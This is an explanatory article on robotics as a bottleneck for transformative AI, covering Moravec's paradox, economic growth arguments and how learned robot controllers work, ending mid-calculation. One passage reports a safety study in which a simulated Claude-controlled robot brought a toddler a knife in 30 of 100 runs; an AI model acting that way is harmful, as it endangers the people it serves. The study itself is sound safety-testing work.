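# Robotics as a bottleneck for transformative AI

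## What it means to call robotics a bottleneck

Robotics is the branch of engineering that deals with designing, building and programming robots. Researchers do not all agree on what a robot is, but the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes a consensus that it is at least a human-made physical object that can sense itself or its surroundings and can act. This definition does not require artificial intelligence (AI). The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) classes early robotic vacuum cleaners and remotely operated surgical robots as robots without AI, and ChatGPT as AI without a robot. Arguments about robotics and the future of AI concern AI systems that control robots, currently called "physical AI". *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026) reports that analysts and people in the industry expect a breakthrough in this area on the scale of ChatGPT's release.

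Control is the software that determines what a robot's motors do from moment to moment. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid (a robot of roughly human shape) to make the bed and bring water for some pills. That request involves most of what roboticists mean by control. Perception turns camera images and touch readings into an estimate of where the bed, the sheets and the resident are. Planning breaks the request into steps and revises them if, for example, the linen cupboard is empty. Navigation finds a route to the kitchen, and locomotion moves the body along it, which for a robot with legs includes keeping its balance. Manipulation is the handling of objects, such as grasping a sheet, pulling it flat or passing over a full cup. In robotics, a "policy" is a program that turns what the robot senses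 into its next actions.

Manipulation gets most of the attention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle objects about as well as people do, and says the companies building them agree. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) describes the software this requires, which must find joint positions that will hold an awkward object, plan the motions to fold a shirt or tighten a bolt in a cramped space, and react at once when something floppy shifts.

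Factories have used robots for decades without solving these problems, mostly by controlling the environment so that they don't arise. In the simplest case, an engineer programs a welding arm with a fixed series of positions, clamps bring every car door to the same spot, and the arm repeats the series all day. If a door arrives two centimetres out of place, the weld lands two centimetres off, because the program specifies points in space, not points on the door. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, but that engineers had to script every motion in advance at great cost. An autonomous robot would sense the door, estimate its position, move a little and sense again. Robots can be autonomous to different degrees. Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*,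 put robots for low-skill labour in early pilots in mid-2025, and robots capable of any task still in research.

### Transformative AI and Moravec's paradox

Transformative AI means AI whose economic effect is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Because the definition depends on results, a highly capable AI system might not qualify. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), economics journalist Arjun Ramani and AI engineer Zhengdong Wang also use an economic measure, because a checklist of tasks might omit some that the real economy depends on. Their benchmark is growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy, where the trend has never exceeded three percent a year, even with electricity and computers. Ramani and Wang expected AI to resemble those inventions.

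The suspicion that physical work in particular will hold AI back is older. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get a computer to play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Ramani and Wang quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's 1994 version, that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", and give tying shoelaces as an example of a task that is easy for people but hard for machines.

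By late 2026, AI systems produce original proofs on long-open mathematical problems, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Robots that handle ordinary objects, however, remain mostly in test facilities and demonstration videos, by Newman's account. He adds that a video is poor evidence that a robot can reliably do even the task it shows, since the recording may be the one success in a hundred attempts.

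Two pieces of work from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, show how uneven the progress is. In August 2025 its researchers found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete a set of tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog on its own because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, with no human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on everything the teams had completed, but they still call robotics far from solved. Connecting to a robot is largely a software problem, and these models are strong at software.

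The second experiment removes that advantage. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. In the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30 percent is not an estimate of the real-world rate. The comparison is still informative because the situations were the same, and the model's general knowledge about toddlers and knives presumably was too.

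How long the paradox lasts depends partly on its cause. The traditional explanation is that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. A newer explanation is a shortage of data. Language models could learn from books and the web, but according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, no comparably large and varied record of robot behaviour exists, and practice costs far more when a failed attempt can break something. If the second explanation is mostly right, the gap could close as developers collect or simulate the missing data.

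### The claim in four steps

A gap in ability is not yet an economic bottleneck. Getting from one to the other takes four steps:

1. Much valuable work is physical.
2. Physical and cognitive work need each other, so cheap cognition alone raises output only so far.
3. The missing input is control, more than robot bodies, prices or rules.
4. Better control would draw investment and deployment.

Few people dispute step 1. Ramani and Wang point out that housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport, which they regard as current limits on growth, all have a large physical component. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) implies that physical tasks take up at least a third of US working hours. Their share of pay is somewhat smaller, since workers whose jobs robots could do tend to earn less.

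Step 2 goes back to the economist William Baumol, who argued in the 1960s that when productivity grows unevenly, the weakest sector can limit the whole economy. Ramani and Wang illustrate this in The Gradient with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where making writing 100 times faster might only double the size of the economy. For example, suppose there are 100 workers, half writing and half building, who each produce one item a year, and people want one think-piece for every building. The economy produces 50 pairs a year. If writing becomes 100 times faster, one writer can supply 100 think-pieces, the other 99 workers can build, and output rises to 99 pairs. Even if writing becomes a million times faster, output cannot exceed 100 pairs, because 100 workers can construct at most 100 buildings. The doubling also assumes that writers who are no longer needed can work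 as builders.

The same logic applies to invention, on which hopes of runaway growth mostly rest. Ramani and Wang describe a research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI summarises instantly, someone still has to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. The tightness of this limit depends on how readily people accept more of one thing in place of another, and on how much work is left for humans. Binder calculates that if humans must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers.

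Step 3 makes the claim one about robotics, and specifically about software. The best argument for it comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly, usually from a distance. Binder observes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. The hardware was good enough for these tasks when a human controlled it. A reader replying to the Inference Magazine essay adds that people become fairly good at an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, made the point more bluntly at Davos in January 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he said that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful.

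There is a real case against, starting with robot hands. According to the Inference Magazine essay, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms in each hand, compared with 9 for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 for the Shadow hand, a well-known research model. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one commercial robot hand had 94 sensors. These figures are slightly dated. Newman reports that some companies now fit thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but that none of these sensors survive heavy use and no robot hand matches the human combination of strength, sensitivity and reliability. He thinks control may be as hard a problem as construction, which is a weaker claim than step 3 requires.

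Binder answers that people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. So the main question is probably how much of the world's physical work a crude gripper could do under excellent control. Welding and moving boxes look promising, but nursing looks much less so.

The other possible bottlenecks are prices and rules. Black (2026) says in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that humanoids need both lower costs and more dexterity. On rules, Ramani and Wang borrow the example of the London Underground, where drivers earned close to twice the national median although the control technology to replace them, at least partly, had existed for decades.

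Step 4 is a conditional claim, and current sales cannot show whether it is true. Denain and Rivière (2026) argue in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that because billions of people do physical work, a robot that could replace them at a fraction of the cost would face nearly unlimited demand. They also stress that robots, unlike software, have to be manufactured one at a time. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

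That calculation treats a robot hour as equal to a human hour, which depends heavily on control. A robot working at a third of human speed would still pay for itself in 18 weeks, but one that needs a full-time minder on the same wage never would. Price and control are therefore harder to separate than step 3 suggests, because a robot that is cheap to buy can be expensive to use if it needs constant supervision.

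### Who makes the claim, and who rejects it

Ramani and Wang supplied the first two steps in 2023 and wrote that a great acceleration of growth seemed highly unlikely without progress in manipulating the physical world. They treated robot control as one hurdle among others, including tacit knowledge, regulation and several unsolved research problems, and argued that the hurdles are worse together.

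Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* considers AI that does cognitive tasks together with advanced robots that do physical ones. It concludes that growth may well accelerate, but that "weak links", the tasks that remain hard, will probably slow the acceleration. Desktop computers now have 100 million times more transistors than the computers available in the 1970s, but their users' productivity has not grown in proportion.

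In *The Robotics Bottleneck*, a short October 2026 piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Pethokoukis (2026) sees plausible reason to think that humanoids are in the very early days of deployment and have further to go than some AI enthusiasts believe. A month earlier, in *What Robot Trucks Tells About the Future of AI and Jobs* (2026), Pethokoukis urged extreme scepticism towards forecasts of job losses that ignore real-world constraints, in offices as well as on the road.

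One rival view is that automating cognitive work is enough for AI to be transformative. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite forecasts that make this view attractive, such as the 10 to 15 percent a year suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A growth rate alone, however, does not show how much of the growth would come from robots. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years. Rough arithmetic gives the rival view some support, since a bottleneck in physical work could still leave room for a very large change. If physical work were a third of the total and AI did all the rest, output could roughly triple before physical work limited it, and a tripling over 20 years is growth of more than 5 percent a year.

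Others see cost as the barrier. Anthropic's economists estimate that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks.

The remaining rival view is that control is missing but general AI will supply it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* takes roughly this view, and expects robots to build robots later and more slowly than AI improves AI. Binder also takes it, arguing that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a machine. He therefore agrees with most of steps 3 and 4 but disagrees with Pethokoukis about how long the shortage will last. Some early evidence supports him. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, outperformed leading robot-specific models at manipulation.

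## How learned robot controllers work

Robot-specific models like those Astra outperformed are mostly neural networks trained on examples of robot motion. They differ in their inputs, outputs and, above all, training data. One household task illustrates these differences. A two-armed robot at a kitchen counter has to pick up a mug somewhere in front of it and hang it by its handle on one peg of a rack.

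The controller's input nearly always includes camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints. Its output is usually a set of target angles, updated 20 to 50 times a second. A simple feedback loop in each motor pushes the joint towards its target, and pushes harder the further the joint is from it. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers per update, so two arms need fourteen. If hanging the mug takes 12 seconds at 50 updates a second, the controller has to produce 600 sets of fourteen numbers, and a few bad sets as the handle meets the peg are enough to spoil the attempt.

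### Copying a human operator

The most direct way to get those numbers is to record a person controlling the robot. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a teleoperation rig called ALOHA from off-the-shelf arms for less than $20,000. The operator moves a small pair of arms by hand and a larger pair copies the motion, while a computer records four camera feeds and the joint positions 50 times a second. The computer stores the small arms' positions as the actions because the gap between the small and large arms' positions determines how hard the robot presses. Recording only the large arms' positions would lose the force. For the mug task, an operator would hang the mug about 50 times from slightly different starting positions, which produces roughly ten minutes of recording.

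During training, the network receives the images and joint angles from one moment of a recording, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it closely predicts what the operator did next. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. With this method, engineers don't have to model the physics of mugs or define success.

A policy trained on an operator's recordings is vulnerable to compounding errors. Suppose it closes the gripper a few millimetres to one side of where the operator would have. The mug now hangs at a tilt that appears in no recording, so the policy's next prediction is a little worse and tilts the mug further. The operator never made that mistake, so the recordings contain no example of recovering from it. A policy with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious slip at each of 600 steps would finish without one only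 55 percent of the time. Small errors can also grow, and if each step amplified the previous error by 1 percent, one millimetre would become 39 centimetres after 600 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents theory in which such exponential growth can occur when a robot keeps reacting to its own errors.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers (transformers are the type of network behind language models). ACT outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single action. A chunk of 100 steps is a grid of 100 by 14 numbers covering two seconds. The robot carries out the chunk, then the network processes new images and produces the next one. To avoid jerks between chunks, the network can instead produce a new chunk at every step, and the robot follows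 a weighted average of all the predictions for that moment.

Averaged over two simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 1 percent without chunking to 44 percent with chunks of 100 steps. It dipped with chunks of 200 and 400 steps, probably because a robot committed to several seconds of motion cannot respond to what happens in the meantime.

The reason for the gain is less settled. Zhao and colleagues attributed it mainly to making fewer predictions, which leaves fewer chances for error. With chunks of 100 actions, a 600-step task needs six predictions instead of 600. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation with a policy that computes a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. It makes as many predictions as a policy without chunks, yet it matched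 or beat chunking across 90 simulated tasks, so having fewer predictions cannot be the main cause.

They offer two other explanations. Human operators react with a delay, so their actions depend on what they saw a moment earlier. In these recordings, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted an action better than the current observation did. Chunking also trains one network to predict an action from observations of many different ages, so it behaves like a group of slightly different models, and such groups tend to be more robust than any single member. When the researchers picked the age of the observation at random at each step, performance again matched chunking, both in simulation and on real robots. Almost every large robot policy still uses chunks, but the original explanation for why they work was at best incomplete.

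ACT is small by current standards, at around 80 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues trained it in about five hours on one consumer graphics card. In real-world tests, it slotted a battery into a remote control in 96 percent of trials but threaded a velcro cable tie in only 20 percent, partly because the black tie was hard to pick out in the camera images. More broadly, each task needs its own network trained from scratch. The objects in these tests started somewhere along a 15-centimetre line, and the method does not prepare ACT for a new kitchen or an oddly shaped mug. It also has no input for words, so a user can't ask it for the blue mug instead of the white one. ACT is now used mainly where computing power is limited. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* (2026), for example, uses it on an entry-level robot computer.

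### Generating actions from noise

There is often more than one good way to hang a mug. Suppose another mug hangs near the free peg, and the operator passes it on the left in half the recordings and on the right in the other half. A network that minimises its average squared error does best by predicting the midpoint, which sends the new mug into the hanging one. ACT addresses this with an extra "style" input that captures differences between demonstrations during training and is set to zero when the robot is working.

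Diffusion Policy, which appeared at about the same time as ACT, takes a different approach borrowed from image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to a recorded chunk, and the network learns to remove it. When the robot is running, the network starts from pure noise and removes noise over several passes until a usable chunk remains.

Many newer policies use a close relative called flow matching. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, set it out as follows. Let y be a recorded chunk, ε a chunk of random noise, and t a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure mixes the two in a straight line:

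yₜ = (1 − t)·y + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean action, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives yₜ, t, the images and the instruction, and learns to output ε − y, the direction from the action to the noise. To generate a chunk, the robot's computer starts from random noise and takes small steps opposite to the network's output. For example, one number in the chunk might be a wrist angle whose correct value is 0.3 radians. If the noise starts at 1.3, ε − y is 1.0, and five steps of 0.2 lead through 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.3.

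When there are two valid answers, the path bends. Pure noise doesn't indicate which answer it belongs to, so the first step moves towards the midpoint between them. As t falls, the partly cleaned value is usually closer to one answer than the other, and the remaining steps move towards that one. The starting noise therefore determines whether the mug passes on the left or the right.

Diffusion policies need more computation than ACT, which produces a chunk in a single pass through the network, while a diffusion policy needs one pass per cleaning step. They also take longer to train. *Bimanual Manipulation Within an 8 GB Budget* cites reference settings of about 200,000 training steps for Diffusion Policy and 100,000 for ACT. It is unclear how much the ability to keep several behaviours apart helps in practice, since Lazzati and colleagues found little sign of it in the diffusion policies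 they trained. Their finding weakens the textbook argument for diffusion policies but doesn't show that they work badly.

### Vision-language-action models

A diffusion policy trained only on mug recordings is still specialized for mugs. Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a vision-language model, which has trained on enormous numbers of captioned images and can answer questions about a photograph, and training it further to output robot actions. They hope that its knowledge of what "mug", "rack" and "blue" refer to will carry over, so that the robot data only has to teach motion.

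Two early models, RT-2 (2023) and the open-source OpenVLA (2024), represented actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. They divided the range of each arm movement into a few hundred intervals, gave each interval its own token, and generated the tokens one by one. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence released π0, which generated actions by flow matching instead. As of October 2026, the newest named model on the company's website was π0's successor π0.7, from April.

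*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a network of about 5 billion parameters in two main parts. The larger is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google's Gemma family. The smaller, an "action expert" with 860 million parameters, uses the larger part's internal signals to generate chunks of 50 action steps by flow matching, in five passes. A chunk lasts one second at 50 steps a second, but the robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk.

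Joining a vision-language model to an action expert is difficult because training the model on robot motion can erase what it learned about language and images. To avoid this, π0.7 uses the action expert's errors to update only the action expert. The vision-language model learns about motion separately, by predicting a compressed, word-like version of the same actions.

For the mug, the network would receive up to four camera views, the joint angles and a text prompt. The prompt names the task and the current stage, such as picking up the mug by its handle. It also gives the attempt's length in steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the attempt contains a mistake. Physical Intelligence uses these labels because it trains on failures as well as successes. The data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, attempts by earlier models, corrections by human operators, first-person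 videos of people, and ordinary web images and text. Without labels, the network would learn an average of clumsy and skilful attempts. With them, the operator can set quality to 5 and mistakes to "false" to get something closer to the best behaviour in the data. Removing the labels made the model slower and less successful on all four tasks tested.

A company with its own robot would then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on recordings of its particular job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle of collecting demonstrations, training, testing and using the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, the robot maker Almond had its two-armed robot removing rough edges from parts used in its own assembly.

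The objection to vision-language-action models (VLAs) is that captioned pictures don't teach a model the physical effects of actions. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* points out that a vision-language model does not learn what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) explains that a VLA can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because web data identify the singer and robot data cover moving things, but it fails to untie a shoelace if no robot recording shows that motion. On unfamiliar tasks, the VLAs tested in the paper often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was.

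Both works come from NVIDIA, which develops a rival design, and the comparison dates from February 2026, before π0.7. Ai and colleagues have since reported that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which they had no laundry recordings, and that it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person gave it step-by-step spoken directions. So the older models do seem limited in performing new motions, and the newest somewhat less so.

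### World action models

A world action model (WAM) starts from a video generator instead. To produce a convincing clip of someone hanging up a mug, a video model must capture something about how handles, pegs and hands move together, and developers hope this carries over to robots.

NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes an informal test of a video model without any robot training. Google's Veo 3.1 received a still image of a robot arm beside a toaster and a prompt for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The arm moved smoothly and did the tasks in the right order, but the lever never went fully down, and the two-fingered gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. Although this was a single attempt, it shows that the model still needs robot data to learn how this particular robot moves.

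The formal difference between the families is short. Write o for what the robot has sensed so far, l for the instruction, a for the coming action chunk and v for the coming video. A VLA models the probability of the actions given the history:

p(a | o, l)

A WAM of the joint type models video and actions together:

p(v, a | o, l)

A WAM of the video-first type splits this into two stages, predicting the scene and then working out which actions would produce it:

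p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, l, v)

Engineers call the last factor an inverse dynamics model, and it is often the easier half. If one frame shows an open gripper beside the handle and a slightly later frame shows it closed around the handle, there is little doubt about what the motors did in between.

The last two expressions are equal by the rules of probability, so the distinction concerns how developers build and train the system, not what it could represent in principle. Averaging a WAM's predictions over all possible videos also gives p(a | o, l), the same kind of distribution that a VLA models. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) uses this common ground to describe both families in one notation, as maps from history and instruction to a probability distribution over outputs. In practice, the families differ in what data the network trained on first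 and whether its training included predicting the scene.

DreamZero, which Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, is of the joint type. They further trained Wan 2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters, on about 500 hours of teleoperated work in homes, restaurants, shops and offices. For the mug, the network would receive recent camera frames, joint angles and the instruction, and remove noise from the next stretch of video and the matching 48 actions together. The robot carries out the actions, which cover 1.6 seconds. The computer then replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with the frames the cameras recorded, so that prediction errors don't accumulate from one chunk to the next.

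Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video it predicted. The robot can closely follow a predicted motion that looks plausible but is wrong, so if the video shows the handle missing the peg, the robot misses it too. Ye and colleagues find this encouraging because better video models should then improve robots without a new control method.

The video-first type is older. UniPi (2023) generated a clip from an instruction, then used a separate network to extract actions from consecutive frames. Its developers had to train the video model from scratch, which most robotics laboratories could not afford. LingBot-VA, a 2026 descendant, starts from an open model in the Wan family and trains it further on 16,000 hours of data from different robots.

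Generating video for every chunk takes a lot of computation, so Yuan and colleagues asked whether a WAM needs to do it after training. Their Fast-WAM learns to predict both video and actions during training. When controlling the robot, Fast-WAM processes the current image once and generates only the actions, which takes less than a quarter of the time their video-first version needs. They compared Fast-WAM with three variants built on the same network, two that generate video while controlling the robot and one that never learned to predict video.

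Hanging a mug was Fast-WAM's worst task in the uncluttered scenes of RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. It succeeded in 58 percent of trials, compared with 71 percent for the joint version, 66 percent for the video-first version and 28 percent for the version trained without video prediction. Averaged over all the tasks, the three versions trained on video were within about a point of each other, and the one without it was eight points behind. In a real towel-folding test, the version without video training succeeded only 10 percent of the time. These results suggest that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict video, and that generating video while the robot is working adds little.

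That reading seems to hold mainly for familiar conditions. *iWAM* (November 2026) reports that Fast-WAM matches the video-first design on tasks like those in its training data but falls well behind on unseen tasks and places. It proposes a network that learns to approximate, in a single pass, the information that full video generation would have supplied. If the finding holds up, imagining the future matters most in the unfamiliar situations where general-purpose robots are supposed to be useful.

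Another weakness of WAMs appears when the gripper brings the mug's handle over the peg and hides the point of contact from the cameras. According to *WAM4D* (2026), most WAMs predict flat images, which can look right while missing the depth and hidden contact geometry that precise work needs. WAM4D trains the network to predict depth as well, then removes the depth-prediction component after training. X-WAM, the system in *Unified 4D World Action Modeling from Video Priors with Asynchronous Denoising* (2026), also builds in three-dimensional structure, and it removes noise from the video and the actions on separate schedules.

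Long tasks are another difficulty. *4D-WAM* (2026) reports tests of LingBot-VA and an improved version on four real multi-stage tasks, with 50 trials per task. Accumulated errors kept LingBot-VA from finishing three of the four tasks, and the improved version completed 11 of its 200 trials (5.5 percent).

Developers are still investing in world action models (WAMs). NVIDIA has released Cosmos 3 Policy, which outputs a predicted camera view along with its actions and comes in versions with 4 billion and 16 billion parameters. NVIDIA has also previewed GR00T N2, a WAM that builds on DreamZero and is the next in a series that began with vision-language-action models (VLAs).

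### A slow model directing a fast one

A robot hanging a mug may have to reason before it acts, for example when the rack is full and it must first take something off. This reasoning requires a large model and can happen every few seconds, while the motors need new targets many times a second. Several systems therefore handle reasoning and motor control separately.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the company's first model for humanoids, divides the work between two networks in one system. A vision-language model called System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and a diffusion network called System 1 turns the result into continuous motion. The names come from the psychology of slow and fast thinking. NVIDIA trained the model on first-person human video, real and simulated robot recordings, and synthetic data, according to *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1*. NVIDIA has since replaced it with N1.6 and N1.7.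 In N1.6, a separate reasoning model breaks a request into steps before the robot acts.

Ai and colleagues separate the levels further. A planning model with the same architecture as π0.7 turns "clean the kitchen" into short written stages such as "open the fridge door". These instructions don't specify how the arm should grip the handle, so a second model, an image generator with 14 billion parameters, draws what the cameras should show a moment later. The fast controller receives both the text and the picture. The system draws a new picture whenever the stage changes, or after four seconds. For the mug, the text might say "hang the mug on the free peg" while the picture shows the handle's angle. This design is very close to a video-first WAM with one still frame in place of a clip, and *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* predicts that the two families will merge.

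A person can also take the slow planner's place by talking π0.7 through a new task. The developers keep the person's instructions as training data for the planner, which can later direct the same task without help.

The drawback is an additional source of errors. A planner can only use skills that the fast controller has, and if it wrongly signals that the mug is hanging, the controller moves on to the next stage anyway. Ye and colleagues criticize modular systems in general because errors can add up across their parts.

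### Learning to walk in simulation

Legged robots mostly learn to walk through reinforcement learning, which doesn't use demonstrations. A program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. For a legged robot, the reward might rise as its speed approaches the requested speed and fall when it wastes energy, moves jerkily or stumbles. Training maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

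A real humanoid learning by trial and error would fall so often at first that it would break before it learned much. Developers therefore train the controller in a physics simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, much faster than real time. Copies that fall over get low rewards, and training adjusts the controller to get higher ones. The finished controller can be a small neural network because its input is mostly joint angles, body tilt and the requested speed, with no images.

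A policy that relies on the exact friction of a simulated floor will fail on a real one. To prevent this, developers usually vary friction, body weight, motor strength and signal delays across copies of the simulated robot, and occasionally push the robots. The policy has to learn to handle the whole range of conditions, which, with luck, includes those of the real robot.

Reinforcement learning in simulation suits walking much better than hanging a mug on a rack. Contact between a foot and the ground is fairly simple, simulators model bodies and gravity well, and "move forward without falling" is easy to score. Hanging a mug involves a slippery glaze, soft gripper pads and a handle scraping along a peg, which are all harder to simulate. A simple reward for getting the mug on the rack also gives an untrained controller little to learn from, because random movements almost never earn it.

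Robots therefore often use both kinds of learning. NVIDIA's workflow for GR00T N1.6 combines whole-body control learned in simulation with the VLA and a separate navigation system. Reinforcement learning is also increasingly used for manipulation, usually as a second stage after imitation. Physical Intelligence trained specialist versions of its earlier π0.6 model this way for jobs such as making espresso and folding boxes, then used recordings of the specialists to train π0.7. In March 2026 the company described an efficient way to add reinforcement learning to a VLA for precise tasks.

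### How a controller keeps track of the past

Most of the controllers above use transformers, and the alternatives differ mainly in how they handle memory. If a robot has to hang three identical mugs and one has rolled behind the toaster, a policy that works only from the current image has no record of the hidden mug.

A transformer can keep past observations, or compressed versions of them, and compare each with the present. This preserves detail, but each additional second of history takes more memory and computing time. π0.7 limits both by taking up to six past frames, one second apart, and compressing them into the same space as a single frame. This was enough for it to do well on tasks that depend on memory, including one that involved swapping three mugs.

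A recurrent network stores a fixed-size summary instead, and updates it at each step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here h is the summary, o is the new observation and f is the network. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the robot has been running, which helps on a small on-board computer and partly explains why recurrent networks are common in walking policies. The summary may lose something that matters later, like the mug behind the toaster. Training is also slow, because the computer has to work through each recording in order.

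State-space networks such as Mamba keep the fixed-size summary but make the update linear in it:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·oₜ

A and B are grids of learned numbers, and in Mamba some of them change with the input. Because the update is linear, the model can process a long recording in parallel during training and still run step by step on the robot. It still keeps only a fixed-size summary of the past, so it may forget earlier information. "Recurrent state-space models" are a different kind of model, despite the similar name. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the models that predict how a scene will develop, which a robot can use for planning.

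### The families side by side

The amount of compute used in training is hard to compare because developers count different things. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* gives rough lower bounds, converted here into hours on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The robot-training stage takes about 500 hours for a small VLA and about 8,400 for DreamZero, a WAM. Most of that gap arises because a WAM has to process roughly ten times as much data per example and DreamZero is a much larger model. Including earlier training on text, images or video, the estimates are around 6,500 hours for the small VLA and 48,000 for a system like DreamZero. But MolmoAct2's developers reported about 9,200 hours for the robot-related stages alone of that more capable open VLA, so a VLA does not always need less compute than a WAM.

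| Family | Where the data come from | Computing cost | Claimed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | About 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task | About 5 hours of training on one consumer graphics card; one pass per chunk | Precise single tasks from very little data |
| Diffusion Policy | Teleoperated demonstrations of the task | About twice ACT's training steps; several passes per chunk | Keeps different ways of doing a task apart |
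| VLA (π0.7, GR00T N1.7) | Web images and text, then demonstrations on many robots; π0.7 adds failures and human video | From about 500 to 9,200 H100-hours for the robot stages | Follows varied instructions and recognises unfamiliar objects |
| WAM (DreamZero, X-WAM, Fast-WAM) | Web video, then robot recordings | About 8,400 H100-hours for DreamZero's robot stage; slow to run if it generates video | Copes with new motions and places |
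| Two-level system | The fast controller's data, plus recordings labelled stage by stage | The fast controller's cost, plus a second large model | Long tasks and complicated requests |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | Trial and error by thousands of simulated robots | Heavy simulation, then a small network on the robot | Walking, running and recovering balance |

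## Growth models with scarce physical work

Suppose none of these controllers becomes reliable in ordinary homes or on building sites for another 20 years, while software learns to do everything a person can do at a computer. According to step 2 of the robotics argument, there would then be a limit to how much richer the economy could grow. Economists estimate that limit with task models. These models treat output as the joint product of many separate tasks. A hospital, for instance, has to diagnose patients, bill insurers, wash people and change sheets. The models represent AI as a huge increase in the supply of some tasks, and the gain in output depends on how well those tasks can substitute for the scarce ones.

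### Remote and in-person work in one formula

Matthew Barnett's 2025 model for Epoch AI, a research institute, has only two kinds of work. R is remote work, meaning anything a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. N is everything that needs a person on the spot. Output Y is

Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R and N both start at 1, so Y does too. α is the weight of remote work, which Barnett sets at 0.34 because a language model classed 34 percent of US job tasks as remote. The parameter ρ determines how easily one kind of work replaces the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If remote work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to in-person work, firms use σ percent more of it relative to in-person work. At σ = 0 the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like the think-pieces and buildings in Ramani and Wang's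 imaginary economy.

When σ is below 1, firms buy a little more of an input as its price falls but spend less on it overall. Farming followed this pattern, and after two centuries of mechanisation it makes up only 1 to 2 percent of US GDP. When σ is above 1, firms buy so much more that total spending rises, as it did on textiles in Britain's Industrial Revolution. Barnett uses both examples and asks which one remote work will resemble.

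Now let AI multiply remote work by 1,000 while in-person work stays where it was. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.34/1,000 + 0.66) ≈ 1.5

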